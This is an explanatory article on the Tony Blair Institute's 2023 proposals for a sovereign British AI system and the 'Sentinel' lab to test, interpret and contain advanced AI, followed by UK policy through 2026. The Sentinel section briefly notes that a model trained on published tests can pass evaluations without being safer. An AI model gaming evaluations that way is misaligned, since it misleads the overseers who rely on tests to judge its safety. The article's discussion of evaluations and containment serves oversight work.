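# The Tony Blair Institute's 2023 proposals for a British national AI laboratory and public computing power

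## The two reports and what the government had already promised

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change is a London think tank that advises governments. Tony Blair, Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016, and one of its largest donors is the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle. In 2023 the institute published two reports under the joint names of Blair and William Hague, who led the Conservative Party from 1997 to 2001 and later served as foreign secretary. *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain* (2023) appeared on 22 February and set out a programme for science and technology as a whole. *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (2023) appeared on 13 June and dealt only with artificial intelligence. The institute announced another joint report, on biotechnology, in *Blair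 and Hague issue joint biotech plan for health-care revolution* (2024).

The pairing drew notice because the two men had been opponents. They had faced each other every week at prime minister's questions, and Hague and Blair (2023), in *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, admitted that neither had imagined writing a report with the other two decades later. For readers abroad, James Phillips, in his newsletter post *S&T*, likened it to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney publishing a plan together. A general election was less than two years off, and Stephanie Smith, in *Parties should heed former leaders' ideas on research funding and public procurement*, read the February report as a bid to influence the parties' election promises. Blair and Hague said openly that they wanted a consensus that could "survive any change of government". With both names on the cover, they could address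 Rishi Sunak's Conservative ministers and the Labour opposition at once.

In February, press coverage focused on proposals other than AI. *Blair and Hague unite in push for new 'digital IDs'* (Hughes, 2023) led on digital identity, and *End Treasury meddling and restructure UKRI, say Blair and Hague* (Times Higher Education, 2023) concentrated on the Treasury's control of research funding. By June, the national AI laboratory was the headline proposal, as in The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI*.

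The title page of the June report, Blair, Hague and colleagues' *A New National Purpose* (2023), lists four authors: Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. Macon-Cooney was the institute's chief policy strategist and Westgarth one of its policy analysts. Phillips, a neuroscientist by training, had advised the prime minister on science and technology in Downing Street. All four had also worked on the February report. The June report's footnotes cite Phillips's own earlier writing to support the claim that British AI depends too heavily on one American-owned company, Google DeepMind.

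### The "strategic state"

In February Blair and Hague described a Britain with almost 15 years of stagnant productivity, flat or falling real incomes, and public services that cost more each year without getting better. They proposed a "strategic state" that would organise itself around science and technology, invest over decades, and use data and software to run services more cheaply. They expected it to be smaller in scope than the existing state and better at what it did. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* highlighted their warning that the country would decline if nobody remade the state.

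Much of the programme concerned how government was organised. Blair and Hague wanted a science and technology unit spanning the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, ministers appointed for their expertise, and research spending exempt from the Treasury's usual value-for-money tests. They also asked for digital identity, a single national system for health data and a new agency to buy risky early-stage products. AI was one of three technologies they singled out, along with biotechnology and climate technology, but they also asked the state to develop its own general-purpose AI.

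Blair and Hague's main example was the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. They argued that it succeeded because ministers had exempted it from normal procedure. That may well be right, but the taskforce had an unusually clear goal and a small set of companies to deal with, so this single case cannot show that research in general would do better under the same exemptions. Blair and Hague conceded part of this in June, when they wrote that an AI taskforce would first have to work out which problems to solve.

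Blair and Hague also argued that Britain was too small to match the spending of the United States and China, so it would have to compete on quality, as Taiwan, South Korea and Israel had done. They worried about a future in which every other country depended on the two big powers for the most important technologies.

### Foundation models, compute and exascale

ChatGPT is built on a type of AI called a foundation model. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release of April 2023, defines foundation models as systems trained on huge volumes of text, images, video or audio, which gives them broad abilities across many tasks. A large language model is a foundation model for text. Earlier AI systems mostly did one narrow job each. Training a foundation model is expensive, but a developer pays for it once and can then adapt the model to many uses, from answering questions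 about tax to summarising medical notes.

Governments took an interest because that first step is so expensive. A foundation model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers loosely inspired by the wiring of the brain. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023), in *The UK foundation models opportunity*, cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Few universities could pay that much. Two months later Blair and Hague put the cost of OpenAI's training runs in the hundreds of millions, and expected billion-dollar runs soon.

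In AI, "compute" means processing power. Most of the arithmetic consists of simple multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that performs them in turn. Such chips are called accelerators. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first designed for video games. Blair and Hague dated the GPU's arrival in AI to 2012, when a network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, revived a method that most researchers had given up on.

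Blair and Hague estimated that the compute behind leading models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, a model in 2033 would use roughly a million times the compute of one in 2023, because ten years allows 20 doublings and 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. They doubted that the pace would hold. But even a few years of it would cause problems for anyone buying computers with public money, because large machines normally take three years from planning to switching on, and in that time six doublings would multiply the requirement by 64.

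Exascale supercomputers, the largest kind, can perform at least a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations a second, according to *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* from UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research. When the British government decided in March 2023 to build one, only one was known to exist, in the United States, according to Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. Scientists use these computers for climate modelling and drug discovery as well as AI. The exascale label is only a rough guide to how useful a machine is for AI, because the usual speed rankings measure high-precision arithmetic and AI training can use much less precise numbers. Britain was weak in those rankings. In February, Blair and Hague put its share of the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers at 1.3 per cent, below Finland's and Italy's.

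### AI as the first priority

OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two reports, and in the second, published in June, Blair and Hague made AI "the core priority for the government over the coming decades". They still called for a strategic state, but now with AI at its centre. In their foreword they wrote that the response to AI was more likely than anything else to determine Britain's future.

Blair and Hague argued that engineers were improving AI by tinkering, without a theory that could predict what a new model would be able to do, so not even its makers knew its full abilities. The few people who understood the work best were in private laboratories, mostly American-owned, and almost none were in Whitehall. Without such expertise, the government could neither foresee how AI would develop nor regulate it competently. Blair and Hague concluded that the state needed its own expertise and computing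 power, and that Britain could use both to influence how the world controlled AI. They wanted the government to reorganise itself, lead in the development of safe AI, and use AI in public services and the economy.

The argument for expertise is easier to accept than the argument for putting AI above everything else. Blair and Hague estimated that the British state was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget. They wanted additional resources on the scale of the HS2 high-speed railway or Labour's planned green investment fund, which means tens of billions of pounds. They asked ministers to find the money by reviewing major spending commitments but did not name one to cut, which leaves their argument for making AI the top national priority incomplete. They were franker about the technology itself, writing that nobody could yet lay out a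 definitive plan for it.

The June report also ranged a long way beyond laboratories and computers:

- **Deepfakes.** AI companies would have to label realistic fake images, audio and video, social-media platforms would face fines for leaving unlabelled ones up, and political advertisers could not use them at all.
- **Public data.** The state would pay for data sets that are costly to collect but useful to many, and would make existing records readable by AI, beginning with the energy sector.
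- **Procurement.** The buying agency from the February report returned, with a high tolerance for failure.
- **Work.** Officials would track which jobs AI was disrupting and plan an "AI Retraining Fund", possibly with a levy on the most automated industries.

The report also made proposals on robotics, semiconductors, open-source models and human control of nuclear weapons. It made so many that some were bound to resemble later government policy, whether or not any minister had read it.

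### The promises on record by 13 June 2023

Blair and Hague acknowledged that the government had already begun to act. Their foreword asked for "a major speeding up and scaling up" of initiatives that ministers had announced. A later measure therefore counts as adopted from their report only if it went beyond what the government had promised before the report came out, since ministers may otherwise have been carrying out their own plans.

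Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 7 February 2023, and Blair and Hague welcomed it in print two weeks later.

The plans for computing were older. While he was chancellor, Sunak launched the UK government's *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022) to examine the country's needs. Its official page dates from June of that year. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired the panel. In February 2023, Blair and Hague urged ministers to carry out the panel's recommendations in full, before it had published any. The panel reported on 6 March and asked for an exascale machine by 2026 and, according to Tech Monitor, a research resource with 3,000 accelerators.

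Nine days later Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, promised money for both ideas. The UK government's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023) set out "in the region of £900 million" for the exascale computer and a new AI Research Resource, a pool of computing for AI researchers, with spending to begin that year. The Budget linked the promise to the review by name, so the February report deserves little credit for it. The money was subject to "the usual business case processes", so officials still had to justify the projects to the Treasury before anyone could build them. The UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, a press release issued the next day, left that condition out.

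Ministers announced the taskforce on 13 March, in an update to their foreign and security policy. *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, covered it along with the Budget, which came two days after the announcement. The taskforce was meant to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in foundation models, although nobody outside government could yet tell what it would produce. On 24 April the government gave it £100 million and said it would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

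The idea was in Whitehall before Blair and Hague published it. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, drafted a memo called *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). The memo urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models, warned against dependence on foreign companies, and proposed using public contracts to strengthen British ones. Blair and Hague made much the same case two months later, when they asked for sovereign general-purpose AI on 22 February 2023. The taskforce followed 19 days after that, so they may have helped to settle a decision that was already close.

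AI safety reached the top of the government's agenda in the weeks before the June report. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. On 7 June, the date given in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety that autumn. A week earlier, dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons. On 12 June, the day before Blair and Hague published their report, Sunak said at London Tech Week that the three companies had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

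Dates alone cannot always show whether a Blair–Hague report influenced the government, because some of the same people were involved with both. Marc Warner, who ran the British AI company Faculty, helped to write the AI Council's April briefing and praised the taskforce in the government's press release. Blair and Hague thanked him in June. In February they quoted a line about "infinite AI interns for everybody" from Matt Clifford, an investor and the chair of a new government research agency. By April, Clifford was advising Sunak on setting up the taskforce. A phrase that appears in both a Blair–Hague report and a ministerial speech is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other. A shared specific number or unusual institutional design would be much stronger evidence if it appeared in no earlier document.

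## A general-purpose AI system built for the British state

In February 2023 Blair and Hague asked the government to "develop and procure sovereign general-purpose AI systems" for use throughout public services. They meant systems like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. They imagined an assistant for every civil servant and frontline worker that could summarise complicated data for people without technical training. It could begin as a better search tool for gov.uk, the government's website. As an example, they cited Bürokratt, an Estonian virtual assistant that tells citizens about services and payments they are entitled to.

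Under the proposal, the government would pursue this in two ways at once. It would buy systems from a consortium of domestic AI firms, which might initially have the best technical expertise. It would also set up an elite public research effort, modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, so that the state had its own experts and owned the technology. Buying is quicker, but the supplier normally keeps both the model and the knowledge of how to build the next one. With a public laboratory, the state's own staff would have that knowledge.

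Blair and Hague wanted to reserve part of Britain's new public computing power for training these models. Departments would bid for time on the machines, and an expert board convened by Number 10 and the Cabinet Office would choose among the bids. They also suggested that the government might eventually manage general-purpose AI as a utility, like water or energy.

The recommendation did not include a budget or specify any firms. Elsewhere in the report, Blair and Hague praised Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer. A consortium of domestic firms would have had to exclude DeepMind, the strongest laboratory in Britain, or count it as domestic even though Google owned it.

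### The case for building, and the money it needed

Blair and Hague predicted that general-purpose AI would soon be foundational to all of society and the economy. They argued that a country that depended entirely on outside suppliers would then risk its security and competitiveness. They thought the technology was mature enough for the government to develop it directly. Since private companies were already spending billions of dollars, they wrote, Britain might have only "a few months" to adopt policies that would let its firms and public sector catch up.

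The forecast was reasonable, but it does not by itself show that the state should build anything. British departments already run on American operating systems, office software and cloud services, and few people think the government should write its own, so AI would have to differ in some relevant way. One plausible difference is that a model can affect the substance of a decision, such as who receives a benefit, while officials cannot read through it as they would a rulebook. Blair and Hague came close to this point when they complained that the state lacked the expertise for democratic oversight. This is a stronger reason for the state to acquire expertise than to build its own system.

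Their warning about dependence combines a security risk and an economic one. The security risk is that a foreign company or government cuts off the supply or tampers with it. A state can reduce that risk without training its own model, by signing contracts with rival suppliers or by keeping copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In February, Blair and Hague did not compare these cheaper options with building a model. The economic risk is that the profits and skilled jobs end up abroad, and a downloaded foreign model does much less to reduce that risk.

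The deadline is the weakest part of the argument. Heavy spending by rivals is a reason to hurry only if Britain can afford to compete with them, and the figures Blair and Hague gave in June suggest that it was far from able to.

| Item | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model | $5 million to $12 million | Lawrence and colleagues |
| Britain's foundation model taskforce | £100 million in total | Blair and Hague |
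| All British state spending on AI | £200 million to £300 million a year | Blair and Hague |
| One OpenAI training run in 2023 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Blair and Hague |
| DeepMind before its merger into Google's AI division | About £1 billion a year | Blair and Hague |

If the taskforce had spent nothing on staff, its £100 million would have paid for about ten training runs like GPT-3's, even at the higher estimate, but not for one at the price of OpenAI's latest. Because compute was doubling about every six months, a state model that matched the leaders in 2023 would have had a quarter of their training compute a year later unless its budget kept growing. The same report said work at the frontier would need "billions of pounds". The institute also complained that technical recruits to the civil service faced a six-month hiring process, longer than the time it allowed for the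 whole effort.

So the proposal depended on whether a model two or three years behind the best would be good enough. It might have been for searching gov.uk, since the task is narrow and the government controls the text. That seems less likely for a general assistant for every official, because officials would have compared it with commercial products they could use at home.

Buying from British firms had a different problem, which was that foreign companies might take them over. Blair and Hague listed DeepMind and InstaDeep, an AI company that the German firm BioNTech had just bought for £562 million, among the promising start-ups sold to foreign owners. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has since described Britain's failure to keep DeepMind onshore as a major strategic loss. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. To keep lasting control over a supplier,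 the government would have needed shares with special rights or a willingness to block takeovers, and the recommendation included neither.

### From building to testing

By 13 June the programme no longer included the state-built system. Blair and Hague still wanted "sovereign, democratically controlled capability", but now as a counterweight to private companies and a basis for regulating them. The public laboratory remained, under the name Sentinel. It would examine the most capable models without trying to advance AI's abilities, though it could design its own models if they were likely to be easier to understand and control. For public services, Blair and Hague now advised departments to start with existing AI for tasks such as allocating casework, drafting text and searching documents.

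Researchers would also get access to other people's models. Blair and Hague wanted the planned AI Research Resource to host open-source models and to arrange access to commercial ones through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send questions to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back without the researcher holding the model. The developer can monitor what the researcher does and can end the access. Blair and Hague rightly counted the monitoring as a safety advantage, but when the developer is American, relying on this access is also the dependence they had warned about four months earlier.

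The one remaining proposal to build a model was small. Blair and Hague asked the government to fund an open, multilingual language model for research, similar to Bloom, which an international group of scientists had trained on a French public supercomputer. Researchers would use it for less than £40 an hour. They cited, as a guide to the price, an open-source version of Meta's LLaMA model that had cost £1.5 million to train. That is 1.5 per cent of the taskforce's budget, though a training cost normally leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the expense of running the model afterwards. They suggested keeping the model on a cloud service with controlled access, so that its development would be open but nobody could simply download it and remove the safeguards. Academics could have learned a lot from such a model, but the health service and the tax office would still have depended on foreign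 suppliers.

Blair and Hague did not explain why they had dropped the larger idea, but cost is the most likely reason. The June report repeatedly compares what Britain planned to spend with what a single company had already spent. In discussing Sentinel, they wrote that it was better not to fund something at all than to give it too little money to be "globally relevant". By that standard, Britain could not have justified building its own ChatGPT with the money available.

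The meaning of "sovereign" changed over time, and politicians and analysts still use the word in at least four senses. It can mean that the state or a British company makes the model. It can mean secure supply, so that nobody abroad can switch the model off, whoever made it. It can mean scrutiny, where officials know enough to test a model and challenge the company that sells it. And it can mean a national industry, where British firms earn money from AI and employ people to develop it.

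A country can have any of these without the others. A hospital that runs a downloaded American model in a British data centre has a secure supply, but the model is still foreign. A British start-up might train an excellent model but refuse to let officials inspect it. A government testing team might understand an American model thoroughly but be unable to keep it available. In February Blair and Hague wanted one programme to provide all four, but by June they were writing mostly about scrutiny.

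The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy school at Cambridge, later defended scrutiny, arguing that Britain already had access to advanced technology but lacked the power to enforce terms on it. On this view, a government that cannot audit the algorithms managing its energy grids has not gained sovereignty through AI. Britain has made more progress on scrutiny than on building models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce, was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. That is a real achievement, although Britain depended on Anthropic for the access and could not have built Mythos itself.

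### The taskforce drops the aim

Ministers changed direction at almost the same time. In April they had wanted the taskforce to build sovereign capability. In the week after Blair and Hague's June report, the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Carter, in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*, still described the £100 million as money for sovereign capability as well as safety, but the government now said a key focus would be safety research before the autumn summit. Hogarth spoke of supercharging "the field of AI safety". Sunak mentioned growth and better public services before safety, and neither man spoke of building a British model.

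The change of emphasis therefore dates from June, between Sunak's announcement of the summit on the 7th and Hogarth's appointment on the 18th. Neither man's statement gave a reason for it. The summit probably explains most of the timing, because a host government needed something to show on safety within five months and could not have trained a competitive model in that time. The budget also suited testing, since £100 million could pay for a good team. Blair and Hague are unlikely to have caused the shift, because their report came out six days after Sunak announced the summit and they were following the same events as he was.

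The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, with the job of testing other people's models. Sunak's government left office in July 2024 without releasing a general-purpose model of its own. Officials may have experimented with smaller systems for particular jobs, but that would fall well short of what Blair and Hague proposed in February 2023.

### Sovereign AI as an investment policy

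Labour revived the word "sovereign", with an emphasis on industry. In January 2025 Matt Clifford, the investor who had helped Sunak set up the taskforce, delivered the AI Opportunities Action Plan to Keir Starmer's government. He recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would work with private companies to give Britain a larger stake in the most advanced AI. Ministers accepted the idea and promised the unit up to £500 million.

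The unit behaves like an investor. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced that in August 2026 the unit had put money into a British company working on new kinds of AI chip. This resembles the first half of the 2023 recommendation, because public money goes to domestic firms. But Blair and Hague wanted the government to be a customer that received a working system for its departments, whereas a shareholder receives a share of any profits. Owning shares in a company does not oblige it to serve the public sector, nor does it keep the company British-owned unless the shares carry special rights.

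The largest sum came on 8 June 2026, when the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a £1.1 billion plan, mainly for hardware. Of this, £750 million was for a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. The chip money included an advance promise to buy £150 million of novel chips from start-ups and British designers. The state-owned British Business Bank would put up to another £150 million into a fund for British hardware companies. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* calls this an "AI sovereignty plan", but the figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). In the foreword, the minister promised to strengthen British capability "while working with trusted partners".

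The government's promise to buy chips that do not yet exist in quantity is close to Blair and Hague's ideas about procurement. In February 2023 they praised the Vaccine Taskforce for using the same method, which guarantees a young company a customer while it is still developing its product. The government has applied the method to chips, where a small British firm might find a niche, but not to training very large models, where competing would mean outspending the biggest companies in the world.

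The Stack's *UK gets $1.5bn AI Hardware Plan* reported in June 2026 that a large coalition would train a sovereign British model on Isambard, the public supercomputer in Bristol, with backing from the bank HSBC and the defence company BAE. This is the closest plan since 2023 to the consortium that Blair and Hague wanted, but they had imagined a group of AI firms supplying the state, and the two named backers are large companies that might use such a model. Isambard also runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, so even a wholly British model would be trained on imported hardware.

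On 12 June, days after the hardware plan came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the American legal publication Lawfare. The models came back on 1 July. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* pointed out that British firms had already started building on a model that they then lost overnight because of a decision in another country. The university called this the entire case for sovereign AI. As the home of Isambard, it has an obvious interest in more spending of this kind, but the example is a good one, and it shows that Blair and Hague were right in February 2023 that dependence on foreign suppliers carried a security risk.

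It is less clear whether a state-built model would have been the remedy. A department that lost its supplier on 12 June would have needed a substitute for 19 days. A British model several years behind the frontier might have kept a simple enquiry service going, but so might an open-weight model already installed on a British computer, at a small fraction of the cost. Neither could have fully replaced the withdrawn models for the work people had chosen them to do. SC Media UK quoted Alwin Magimay of the consultancy PA Consulting as saying that domestic hosting, open-weight models and the freedom to move between suppliers give a country "operational sovereignty", but that it still has a strategic dependency if companies elsewhere control the most capable models.

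Pressure for a clearer policy grew over the summer. MPs had already warned that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for critical technology and asked for a sovereignty strategy. DSIT had published the hardware plan under Starmer, but by late July Andy Burnham was prime minister. Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that the drive to reindustrialise Britain centred on building AI chips at home, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026).

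The Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts that advises the prime minister, sent advice to the minister for AI in July, and it became public on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reported that the council defined sovereignty in terms of influence and wanted Britain to be able to make strategic choices and pursue its own priorities. It asked for coordinated decisions, investment in skills and data, and trusted access to leading models. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, emphasised the council's warning that Britain could end up buying AI without developing its own unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms. The council wanted both secure supply and a national industry, but these compete for money, and a minister would still have to decide how much to spend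 on each.

Five days later John Healey, the chancellor, gave a partial answer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed measures for the coming Budget, including another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest directly in British companies, new chip-design facilities in Edinburgh, and £120 million in new money for the AI Security Institute. Narayan said that Britain could not afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas. Yet the government still expected to depend on American companies for the most capable systems. The package included a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which OpenAI and Anthropic would support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

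### The institute's position in 2026

By then the institute had given up on national self-sufficiency. In his foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), published on 19 January, Blair calls the instinct to build everything at home understandable but wrong. He writes that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow, and impossible for most countries. The press release, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), said more bluntly that no country can be fully sovereign in AI. Alexander Iosad, one of the paper's five authors, had contributed to the June 2023 report.

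The institute now defines sovereignty as agency, meaning a state's ability to make deliberate choices about how it uses and governs AI. It proposes that governments sort their needs into three groups. They should control the few things too important to leave to others, such as sensitive data. Where they cannot own a technology, they may be able to steer it through regulation, standards and public contracts. For the rest, they will have to depend on foreign suppliers and should negotiate the terms. The institute also distinguishes countries that use a partnership to learn how to make things from those that adopt a finished product they can neither alter nor check.

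It advises governments to concentrate on having enough domestic computing power for inference (running trained models) and to leave training frontier models to others. They should sign multi-year agreements with the leading companies that include guaranteed capacity, stable prices, audit rights and clauses against interruption. If they need their own model, they can adapt an open-weight one to local needs.

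The reasons are mostly about money. The institute estimates that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and that training a leading model now costs billions of dollars. The graphics processors alone for Colossus 2, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, probably cost more than $6 billion, several times Britain's entire £1.1 billion hardware plan. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* also found self-sufficiency structurally infeasible for almost any country, because the supply chain has choke points at every stage from minerals to models. Chatham House likewise concluded that middle powers could not achieve complete independence but could have some control and leverage.

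Britain is not among the six countries that the institute studied in detail, so the paper does not directly assess the British proposal of 2023. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, who later co-wrote the paper, had been more direct about Britain the year before. In Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, he said that the country had a slim chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI, and that its best hope was to lead in adopting it.

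The 2026 paper refines the aim Blair and Hague set out in 2023 but reverses their method. They objected to being "entirely dependent" but did not ask for complete independence. The institute still shares that objection, and still wants expertise inside the state and some computing power at home. In February 2023 Blair endorsed public ownership of general-purpose AI and a state laboratory modelled on OpenAI. In January 2026 he told leaders to resist the urge to own every model, and his institute advised most governments against training frontier systems at all. His position had begun to change in June 2023, when the second report omitted the state-built system. The cost of training has risen since then, which has made the later position easier to defend.

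The newer advice also has a weakness, which the events of June 2026 exposed. A clause against interruption binds only the company that signs it, and Anthropic withdrew its models because the US government required it to. Britain would also need a promise from the US government, or a fallback model already running in Britain. The institute does recommend domestic computing for such emergencies, and an open-weight model could run on it, but the service would be worse than the one it replaced.

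## Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory

In June 2023 Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory, with "Sentinel" as a placeholder name, to test, understand and control advanced AI. They no longer wanted the state to build its own version of ChatGPT. Sentinel would be a physical laboratory in the public sector with strong links to companies, and other countries could join. They hoped it would be regulating AI internationally within five years.

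The institute gave three reasons for not leaving this work to companies, although it thought many of the leading firms had behaved very responsibly so far. Competition rewarded firms for putting other things ahead of safety. A firm that controlled very advanced AI might become more powerful than a state. Officials also could not regulate what they could not understand or predict. Only the third reason directly supports creating a laboratory, since the first two call for legal limits on companies, which research alone cannot provide.

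### What the laboratory would do

Sentinel's first objective was to find ways to "interrogate and interpret" advanced systems. Researchers interrogate a model through tests called evaluations, in which they set it tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, and record how far it gets. They interpret a model by looking inside the neural network to work out how its numbers produce a particular answer. A few evaluations existed in 2023, but Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to establish which were worth using and to invent better ones. It would concentrate on the most capable models and develop ways to contain them while also devising regulation.

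Some of the tests would have to stay secret. If a model's training text includes a published test, the model can learn the answers and pass without being any safer, a problem Blair and Hague saw early. But secret tests are awkward for a regulator, because a company can reasonably ask what standard it has to meet. Driving examiners publish the standard and keep the route secret, and Sentinel would have needed to do something similar.

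The second objective was to keep Britain and its partners close to the leading edge of AI, so that governments could get advice from people who did not work for a company. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligent AI was likely within the next two years, and help coordinate a slowdown. Any such warning would have been very uncertain, since Blair and Hague wrote elsewhere in the report that nobody could make precise predictions about AI's progress in the coming years. But it might still have improved on the advice ministers were getting. According to Blair and Hague, the government's advisory channels had missed both the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. A coordinated slowdown is harder to imagine, because they gave Sentinel no power to order one and did not explain why companies, or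 countries outside the scheme, would go along with it.

Sentinel was supposed to assess the frontier and not push it further "absent safety improvements". That condition would allow the laboratory to build a more capable system as long as it was also safer, and the laboratory would presumably decide whether it was. People who understand the best models well enough to advise governments on them can often build something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with safety as a stated purpose and went on to lead in capability. A public laboratory has no product to sell, so it would face less commercial pressure, but the ministers funding it might well have asked for something to show voters.

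The third objective was to fund kinds of AI that companies were neglecting. Blair and Hague worried that firms were concentrating on large language models because these models were easy to commercialise, even though people might also misuse them. They wanted Sentinel to look for algorithms that researchers could understand and control, and that could match the abilities of language models if scaled up. They had in mind the long neglect of neural networks, particularly in Britain, which had left the country's institutions unprepared when neural networks came to dominate the field.

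The general argument is sound, because a funder that backs several approaches is less likely to be caught out like that again. History is less encouraging about the search for interpretable algorithms. Older methods were often easier to follow, but neural networks displaced them by gaining more from extra data and computing power, and in 2023 no interpretable alternative came close to GPT-4. If Sentinel had succeeded, it would also have had to decide whether to publish an algorithm as powerful as a language model, which would be a second route to very capable AI.

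### The four red lines

Blair and Hague set four conditions for Sentinel's design. They called these red lines because they thought the laboratory would probably fail if the government broke any of them.

The institute said Sentinel would need enough money to work at the cutting edge. The institute did not propose a budget, but for reference it gave DeepMind's, about £1 billion a year, and assumed that most of this had gone on salaries and computing. That was more than three times the highest figure it gave for the British state's annual spending on AI. Later plans for a European laboratory were much more expensive. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power, or roughly ten times DeepMind's budget each year.

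The institute warned that having no laboratory would be better than having one with too few resources to be "globally relevant". It did not explain why, but the reasons are easy to infer. Even a weak laboratory would hire some of the few people who could do the work well. Ministers could point to it when asked who was checking the companies. And if its researchers could study only small or outdated models, their findings might reassure the public about newer models they had never examined.

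The warning is more convincing for Sentinel's work on developing new kinds of AI than for its testing. There is probably a level of funding below which trying to develop new kinds of AI at the scale of the big companies is a waste of money. For testing, that level is much lower, because the company has already paid to train the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published the month after the June report, pointed out that researchers can develop evaluations effectively through an API. They need the model itself to study its internal workings, but they may not need the latest one.

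Blair and Hague's example of Mila, a Montreal institute led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also weakens the case for a threshold of £1 billion. They cited it as proof that publicly funded laboratories could do first-rate research, and said in a footnote that it ranked 22nd in the world for the most highly cited AI papers despite a relatively small budget. The ranking came from an analysis by one of the report's authors and an AI analytics company, and they admitted that such measures had significant limitations. Still, if Mila could do useful work on much less, the £1 billion looks like the price of pursuing all of Sentinel's objectives at once, and a government with less to spend could have picked one.

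Blair and Hague's next condition was that Sentinel have legal freedoms like those of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that Parliament created through a 2022 law. ARIA chooses its own programmes, and the law exempts it from standard procurement rules and leaves it outside the Freedom of Information Act. Faster hiring was a large part of the appeal. In February, Blair and Hague had complained that pay controls dating from 2010 were making public laboratories lose talent they had developed.

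However, ARIA funds research, and nobody relies on it to decide whether a product is dangerous. A body that judges companies owes the public more openness than a funder does. Blair and Hague wanted AI under democratic control, so they should have said which of ARIA's exemptions Sentinel would lose as it took on regulatory work.

Blair and Hague also wanted a technical expert in charge, "such as the leader of a frontier-industry lab", and legislation if necessary to keep bureaucracy out of the way. Such an expert would know where to look for problems, but would probably come from one of the few companies Sentinel would examine, and might own shares in it. For industry experts who spent a year in government, they suggested a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They did not mention a similar safeguard for Sentinel's director,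 who would have had far more influence.

The last red line was strong information security, to stop dangerous models from leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems inside the laboratory. The need for this is hard to dispute, because a building that held the code of several leading AI companies would be a target for foreign spies. But Blair and Hague also wanted to give access to visitors from international organisations and to share staff and knowledge with partner countries, and each new partner would make the laboratory's information harder to protect.

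### Bringing in the companies

Under the plan, companies could at first voluntarily pledge to give Sentinel their code and other details of their models for analysis, and the government might reward them with public data for training new models. If enough countries supported the approach, sharing could become a legal requirement. Blair and Hague also suggested international legislation to make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size. Companies might have to put any model above a set level of capability through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying it to the governments of participating countries.

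The last of these was the most practical, because a government can decide what it buys without a treaty. It was also narrow, because a company could still have publicly released a model that failed the test, or avoided the test by giving up its sales to the British state. The rule would have become stronger as more countries joined, and much stronger if the United States had.

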